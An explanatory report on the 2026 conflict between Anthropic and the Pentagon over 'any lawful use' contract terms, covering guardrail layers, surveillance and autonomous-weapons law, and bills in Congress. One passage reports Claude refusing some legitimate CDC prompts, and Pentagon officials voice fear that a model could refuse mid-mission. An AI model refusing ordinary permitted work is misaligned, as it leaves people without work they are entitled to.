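# Safety-focused AI companies and government pressure to relax guardrails

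## What guardrails are and what the Pentagon asked companies to remove

A safety-focused AI company develops advanced artificial intelligence and makes concern about its dangers part of its stated purpose and public identity. Some of these companies also sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may want uses that the company has ruled out. In the United States this became an open conflict in early 2026. The Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, wanted its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave way on most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within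 days the Department formally labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Department on the evening of Trump's order.

A guardrail is any limit on what an AI system will do or on what people may do with it. Suppliers set these limits through the model's training, software that monitors the model in use, a written usage policy, and the contract with the customer. Where a limit is set determines who can lift it and whether anything happens when someone ignores it.

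### Four places where a limit can sit

Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge quantities of text. Developers then train these models further to encourage some behaviors and prevent others. For example, Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard part of the dispute. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles about weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting values such as privacy and political freedom. Limits trained into a model apply wherever it is used, so Claude can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic watching.

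Live monitoring uses a separate program, outside the model, to check activity as it happens and flag or block whatever looks dangerous. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the commercial version of Claude has a monitor that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security customers, has a much weaker monitor. It records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI keeps full control of its "safety stack", the monitoring and filtering software it runs around its models, including for Pentagon work.

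Automatic limits can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and Judge Lin found no sign in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result.

A usage policy is a set of written rules on permitted and forbidden uses, which the customer accepts as a condition of service. Anthropic had a separate policy for Pentagon work, with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic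 has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the Department does with Claude.

Two sides negotiate a contract for one deal, whereas a supplier can write a usage policy alone and apply it to many customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, for instance, the Department will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department broke this term. Judge Lin treated policy and contract as a single layer, which makes sense in law because a policy binds a customer only if the customer has agreed to follow it. The distinction is still useful here because the Pentagon demanded a new contract term whose effect was to cancel the old policy.

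The distinction also explains how two seemingly contradictory statements can both be true. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that to the best of its knowledge its two exceptions, which were written prohibitions, had not affected a single government mission. The D.C. Circuit was referring to limits encoded in the model when it wrote that restrictions in Claude had, more than once, stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

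### Why a company worried about AI sells it to the military

Anthropic easily qualifies as a safety-focused company. It publishes research on the effects of language models on society, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns publicly for AI safety. In the litigation, the company said that separating Claude from the usage limits it considers essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". OpenAI also presents itself as safety-focused. It lists three "red lines", the companies' term for uses they say they will not support under any contract: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also says it held back from classified work until it felt its safeguards were ready. The label "safety-focused" rests on what a company says about itself, and its conduct may not match.

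In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic works with the Pentagon because democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocratic adversaries. On this view, refusing defence work would itself be a safety failure. He said national-security agencies were already using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) to put them on the government's classified networks. OpenAI similarly argues that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their forces. It adds that a good outcome will require close collaboration between the government and AI developers.

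Neither company gives money as a reason. Amodei mentioned revenue only to say that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But both companies are sellers describing their own motives, and the sums on offer were not trivial.

### From first use to "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, according to the court's earlier *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Anthropic dates its support for the military from June 2024. Claude Gov followed in March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the company's policy against mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was in force.

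In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it expand its use of AI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that each company received a contract worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. The Pentagon did not say which missions it had in mind. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches.

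The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department and Anthropic started discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial AI models to the Department's three million personnel. The site opened in December, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a new term allowing the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses".

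On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, turned this position into a rule for every supplier. His memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), is mostly about speed. He wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model reliably do what people intend. In a short section on "Responsible AI" near the end, Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 8 July.

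An "any lawful use" clause (some versions read "all lawful purposes") removes the supplier's own list of exclusions without naming any particular use, leaving the law as the only limit on what the customer may do. Read literally, the demand concerned policy and contract. Hegseth's one complaint about training concerned "ideological 'tuning'" that makes a model's answers less truthful. He did not ask suppliers to remove refusals, such as the one on chemical weapons, or to switch off monitoring. OpenAI's deal supports this reading, if the company describes it accurately, because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and still declined to supply models with the guardrails off. But Hegseth later went further in public than the memorandum had. On 27 February he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and a supplier could reasonably wonder whether that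 would still allow trained refusals.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said it supported all lawful national-security uses of AI apart from those two.

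Both exceptions are narrower than they may sound. On surveillance, Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He objected to large-scale domestic surveillance, including the use of AI to assemble a picture of someone's life from records that the government can already buy without a warrant. On weapons, he accepted partly autonomous systems like those used in Ukraine, and he allowed that even fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the proper oversight does not exist yet. He offered to work with the Department on research to improve reliability, but said it had not accepted. Anthropic treats mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology would not change, whereas the limit on weapons could in theory lapse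 as the models and the controls around them improve.

Pentagon officials describe the limits Anthropic kept as a much broader power over military decisions. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions, and Hegseth spoke of "veto power". But the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

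Michael has also disputed the count. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His claim conflicts with the undisputed record of what Anthropic was still refusing in the talks, though he may have been describing the terms from before the concessions.

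### The break

By January both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI inside democracies, and Hegseth said the Department would not employ models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The dispute worsened after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told the news site Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked one at Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the raid, and that "everything's on the table", including an end to the partnership (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The same episode appears to have come up later in court, where the government's record did not show whether the executive had been worried about the legality of the use, its morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the Department, before it took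 any action, that Anthropic had no objection.

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then said the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. This formal finding lets the government exclude a supplier's products from certain purchases. Alternatively, he said, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

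Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as indispensable to it. He said the Department was free to choose another supplier and that Anthropic would help with the handover.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, a ban that, as worded, covered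 even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose so broad a ban, and that it would challenge any designation in court.

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that evening, Washington time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Department agreed with prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and with human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement included both. On their face, these terms are close to the two limits for which the government had just expelled Anthropic. OpenAI says that it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

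Hegseth then signed formal determinations, dated 3 March, under two statutes. The better known is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's national-security systems. The other is Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing, which Anthropic (2026) challenged in a separate petition to the appeals court. The talks were still going on the morning of 4 March, when Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the determinations that day. On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer gave instructions to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

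By early December 2026, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk. One federal court had ruled against the Section 3252 designation, while another had upheld the one under Section 4713. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its case and was waiting for a decision. The government had opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

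## What the law already permits, and the view that legislatures should set the limits

A contract that allows "any lawful use" prohibits only what the law prohibits. For the two uses that Anthropic refused, American law is looser than the phrase may suggest. Congress and the courts have not settled large questions about purchased personal data, and the main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

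### Surveillance and the records anyone can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. For decades the courts held that people lose most of this protection for information they hand to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in 2018, when it held five to four in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. In that case the government had forced the company to hand over the records. The justices did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker, a firm that collects and resells personal information. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that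 it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases.

The two main sets of rules on intelligence gathering do not close the gap. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government must normally persuade a special court that a person in the United States is working for a foreign power before it can wiretap them. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target, which also lets them collect what Americans say to those foreigners. Buying a file from a broker is not wiretapping, so it generally falls outside the Act. President Ronald Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333 governs much of the collection that the Act does not cover. It allows agencies to keep certain kinds of information about Americans, including "publicly available" information, which the Pentagon's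 2016 manual for its intelligence staff defines to include anything the public can buy. OpenAI's contract with the Department lists both the Act and the order among the laws the Department must follow.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, explained to Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that brokers do not separate Americans from foreigners in the datasets they sell to the military. A language model that searches those datasets for foreign intelligence will therefore analyse Americans too. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, the other guest, thought domestic surveillance lay outside the Department's traditional work. Toh replied that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, belongs to the Department. The NSA's director had confirmed to Wyden in December 2023 that the agency buys records of internet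 traffic, including traffic that never leaves the United States.

Duffy said agencies could buy, combine and analyse this information "all within a purely lawful framework". Toh thinks doing so on a large scale conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, although he accepts that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has dealt with the question directly. Under an "any lawful use" clause, this uncertainty favours the government, because its own lawyers decide first what is lawful and people who never learn of a search can hardly challenge it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

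What language models change is the cost. Justice Samuel Alito observed in 2012 that, before computers, the best protection for privacy was practical, because watching someone for a long time was difficult and expensive. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of a word. When Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025, its list price was $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Suppose an agency has already bought records on a million people and wants a short profile of each:

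| Item | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Records the model reads per person | 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words |
| Profile it writes per person | 1,000 tokens, about 750 words |
| Cost of reading | 20 billion tokens × $1 per million = $20,000 |
| Cost of writing | 1 billion tokens × $5 per million = $5,000 |
| Total | $25,000, or 2.5 cents per person |

An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about 500 working years. With ten times as many records per person, running the model would cost $205,000. These figures exclude the price of the data and the work of matching records to names, either of which might cost more than the model. But reading the records, which used to limit this kind of surveillance because of the labour involved, would cost almost nothing.

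In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

President Trump took a different approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It forbids national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". If buying data is lawful, as the agencies believe, the ban doesn't affect how they use the data they buy. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed its assurances on civil liberties as lip service.

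### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

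Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not set a minimum level. In 2018 the United States told a United Nations meeting on these weapons that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control. So a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launch could satisfy the rule without approving each strike.

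The other requirements are more concrete. The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and military lawyers must review the weapon. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. Some systems don't need this approval, such as those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles while a human supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the requirement when the military need is urgent.

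None of this bans fully autonomous weapons. Toh told Hendrix that the Pentagon has merely set up a process through which senior leaders may approve them. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's policy because it ruled out weapons that the Pentagon could approve. Toh said Congress had recently required the Pentagon to report when it waives its safeguards, which he called "the bare minimum". Proposed legislation before Congress would give the secretary 30 days to report a waiver, including the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long it should last.

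The law of war also requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians, and Toh doubts that fully autonomous weapons can do this. If he is right, many uses of these weapons are already unlawful, and an "any lawful use" clause would not allow them. But the Pentagon would usually judge this itself, often in secret and before any outsider knew about the weapon.

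The directive also barely addresses AI that recommends targets to humans. Brianna Rosen, who heads the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, pointed out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that militaries have already used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. She added that neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm to civilians. Anthropic's limit would not cover these systems either, as long as a human makes the final decision on each attack.

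In his June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter a week later that a hasty rewrite could cut testing short or weaken commanders' ability to use judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted a narrower update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

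### The case for leaving the limits to legislatures

If the law is this loose, one response is to change it. On this view, elected legislators should decide which military and intelligence uses of AI are acceptable, a question that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over but neither should settle. The legislators' decision should bind the government whichever supplier it uses.

Rosen thinks companies started writing their own limits because of gaps in the law, but she regards those limits as a poor substitute for public rules. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress. Neither its terms nor Anthropic's forbid mass surveillance of foreigners, which has worried US allies since Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers,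 whereas a statute would have applied whichever supplier it used.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, objects to companies making these choices even when they choose well. He praises Anthropic for resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets must not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also thinks that publishing its principles only makes a company transparent, because the people affected by those principles never gave it authority to decide for them.

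Abiri supports this with two facts about Claude's constitution. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the document does not govern military models at all, a somewhat stronger claim than Anthropic made. He also cites a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for an AI model. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. This is decent evidence that a company's values can differ from the public's, but the main differences he reports concerned objectivity and accessibility, so we can infer little about the participants' views on weapons or surveillance.

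Another argument is that voluntary limits may not last. Abiri points to OpenAI, which announced personalized ads in January 2026 after Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. Government policy can change just as easily. Trump's June memorandum replaced President Joe Biden's memorandum on the same subject without a vote. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into law. He says this would make them "a clear, credible commitment".

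Some companies accept at least part of this argument. OpenAI said in principles published on 8 July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, although in late November Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still treated which uses OpenAI meant as an open question. Duffy would like AI companies to campaign for stronger privacy law, though she notes that this could hurt them because they built their own products on large amounts of data.

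Letting legislatures set the limits does not guarantee cautious ones. Congress could pass a law that expressly allows the uses Anthropic refused. Anyone who objects to company limits only because nobody elected the company would then have to accept that law. But someone who thinks mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, as Anthropic does, would still have a reason to refuse.

### What Congress has done since March

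Democrats in Congress started writing bills soon after the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By 11 March, Senator Adam Schiff of California was drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). On 17 March, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

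The bill is weaker than this on weapons. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, quoted it as barring lethal use "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which borrows the vague standard of Directive 3000.09. The secretary could also waive the ban in writing, according to the summary in Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's surveillance section may be stronger. According to the same summary, the Pentagon would need an "individualized legal basis" before using AI to monitor people in the United States. If that requirement covers bought data, it would rule out profiling a million people at once to find people of interest.

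Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed tighter limits on weapons on 2 June. Her bill would generally ban fully autonomous weapons but allow semi-autonomous systems for missile defence and for tracking and prioritizing targets, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The bill had no co-sponsors. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

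That annual bill has become the main hope for turning any of these limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found that its language on AI mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content:

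- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- Commanders must keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona.
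- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also put the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. But it broadly supports autonomous weapons and would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang found it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The text that has advanced furthest in the Senate therefore does less about surveillance than about weapons, even though existing law is weakest on bought data.

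The House committee's version directed the Pentagon to update its directive and left it more discretion. The full House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), though MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gave the count as 219 to 206. The House bill would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department.

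The Senate has not debated its own version. A motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, blamed Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. He did not cite AI as a reason. In mid-November committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate language, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

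### The clause that changed between drafts

Government buyers can also set or remove limits through standard contract terms, without a vote in Congress. On 6 March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a new clause for AI contracts that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explained that contractors could not have refused to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies. The clause would also have overridden commercial terms that the government had already accepted. It would have brought something like Hegseth's policy to civilian agencies, and it might have covered refusals trained into a model, which his January memorandum did not clearly do.

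Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft in June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* listed the retreat from the sweeping licence among the draft's main protections for contractors. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September for new solicitations from 19 October. The final clause does not appear to include the lawful-use licence. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe rules on data, ownership, subcontractors and accuracy, but no such licence.

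The government kept considerable power over suppliers. It can suspend use of a model at any time and test the model for bias, safety and any other factor it chooses, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its normal purchasing rules that it can withdraw without a vote. The clause leaves Hegseth's separate instruction for Pentagon contracts in place.

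This history gives some support to people who want these decisions made in public. GSA published its drafts, asked for comments, and then dropped the most sweeping terms. Hegseth, by contrast, issued his rule as an internal order. But much of the pressure on GSA came from companies protecting their technology and their business, so the process was open but not especially democratic.

### Slow legislatures and secret uses

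One objection to leaving the limits to legislatures is that they have had years to act and mostly have not. The House bill on purchased data died in 2024. In 2023, members of both parties proposed banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, and that ban is now part of a stalled defence bill. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command running by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

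Even legislatures that regulate AI may exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is among the broadest AI statutes, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Each national parliament therefore has to decide whether to set its own limits.

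Supporters of legislation can reply that many of the rules they want would not need frequent updates. A ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how good the latest model is, and neither does a rule that an agency needs a specific reason to profile an American. Legislators could leave the technical details to regular reviews by the Pentagon. Government policy is also not always quicker than legislation; the deadline for Directive 3000.09 was apparently missed. Congress has a regular opportunity to legislate through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to use this year's bill.

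Secrecy is harder to deal with, because members of the armed services and intelligence committees can see classified information but depend heavily on what agencies choose to tell them. From 2006, for example, a secret court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that few people thought went so far. The public found out through Snowden in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it in its existing form. Legislation worked in the end, but for years the program had counted as lawful under a secret reading of the earlier law.

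The Senate draft would make this kind of thing easier to discover, because weapons would have to keep records of how they chose targets and the Pentagon would have to log failures. These records would help only if investigators could get them and officials cared about what they showed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made a similar point in his half of the commentary with Nguyen. He thought the language on accountability in Trump's June memorandum was sound, but wrote that some people fear parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules.

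Even a good statute would come too late for a company in Anthropic's position. In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, while the Senate committee's limits have awaited debate since June. Until Congress acts, the government and its suppliers have to settle the terms between themselves.

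## The view that the government should decide, within the law

Pentagon leaders argue that the elected government decides what the military does, that the law limits the government, and that a company that sells to the military should not add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, has made this case at greater length than anyone else in the administration.

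### Who answers for military decisions

Shortly before the break with Anthropic, Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, he said a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" has no place in that process. Hegseth made the same point more angrily on 27 February, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

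In April the appeals court refused to suspend the supply chain designation while it heard the case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory" for the military, according to WFMD. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. O'Neill (2026), its chief legal affairs officer, wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that control of military operations "can't rest with a private permission structure".

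The accountability argument is strong. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, and a court-martial can try an officer who gives an unlawful order. Amodei answers mainly to Anthropic's board and shareholders. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using models from four companies would have to follow four sets of company rules on top of military law. A company that calls its own technology dangerous also gives the government a reason to want control of it. Foretek (2026) reported in November that a Trump-aligned think tank had cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in urging the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

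Michael told the reporters, "We want guardrails," as long as they suit military work. He thinks existing surveillance law and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons already provide most of the guardrails needed. According to Zeale, Michael wrote after Amodei's public refusal that the Pentagon would "ALWAYS adhere to the law" but would not bend to the whims of one for-profit company.

The gaps in the law on purchased data make this less reassuring, and so does one of Michael's complaints. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that Anthropic "didn’t want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system. But during the February standoff, Fortune (2026) reported that the Department had publicly said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. Both statements can be true if the Department does not regard the bulk collection of public information as surveillance. In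 that case, Anthropic's limit would have restricted something the Department wanted to do. Anthropic disputed parts of Michael's account and said the protections it wanted were narrow and were not a response to any existing use of Claude.

Supporters of this view also point out that other companies accept the Pentagon's terms. Michael compared Anthropic with Google, which withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after its employees protested. Google later resumed military work, and Michael hoped Anthropic would do the same. The other companies' acceptance is good evidence that the Pentagon can find willing suppliers, but weaker evidence that the terms are wise, since the suppliers are competing for the same contracts. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes" only alongside written terms on surveillance and the use of force.

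### The fear that a model will fail in combat

Michael also argues that a supplier's limits could get people killed. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports his account of how defence leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean. Michael feared that a guardrail or refusal could leave troops at risk with no other supplier to turn to. On a podcast in March, he said he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

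Michael gave two examples there, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). The first was Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. If the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, he argued, a human operator might not be able to make out the target, whereas intercepting the missile automatically in space would endanger few people. For the second, he asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones attacking a military base while the soldiers are asleep.

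Probably few people would object to either system. On a plain reading, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover both, so Michael has found a real drawback of the ban. But these are also the easiest cases for autonomy, because the targets are machines and a slow human decision would defeat the purpose. The Pentagon's own directive already has looser rules for supervised systems that defend a base from incoming missiles. An exception for missile and drone defence would allow both systems and leave the rest of Anthropic's ban in place. It is also not obvious that either job needs a language model. Since 1980, US Navy ships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically.

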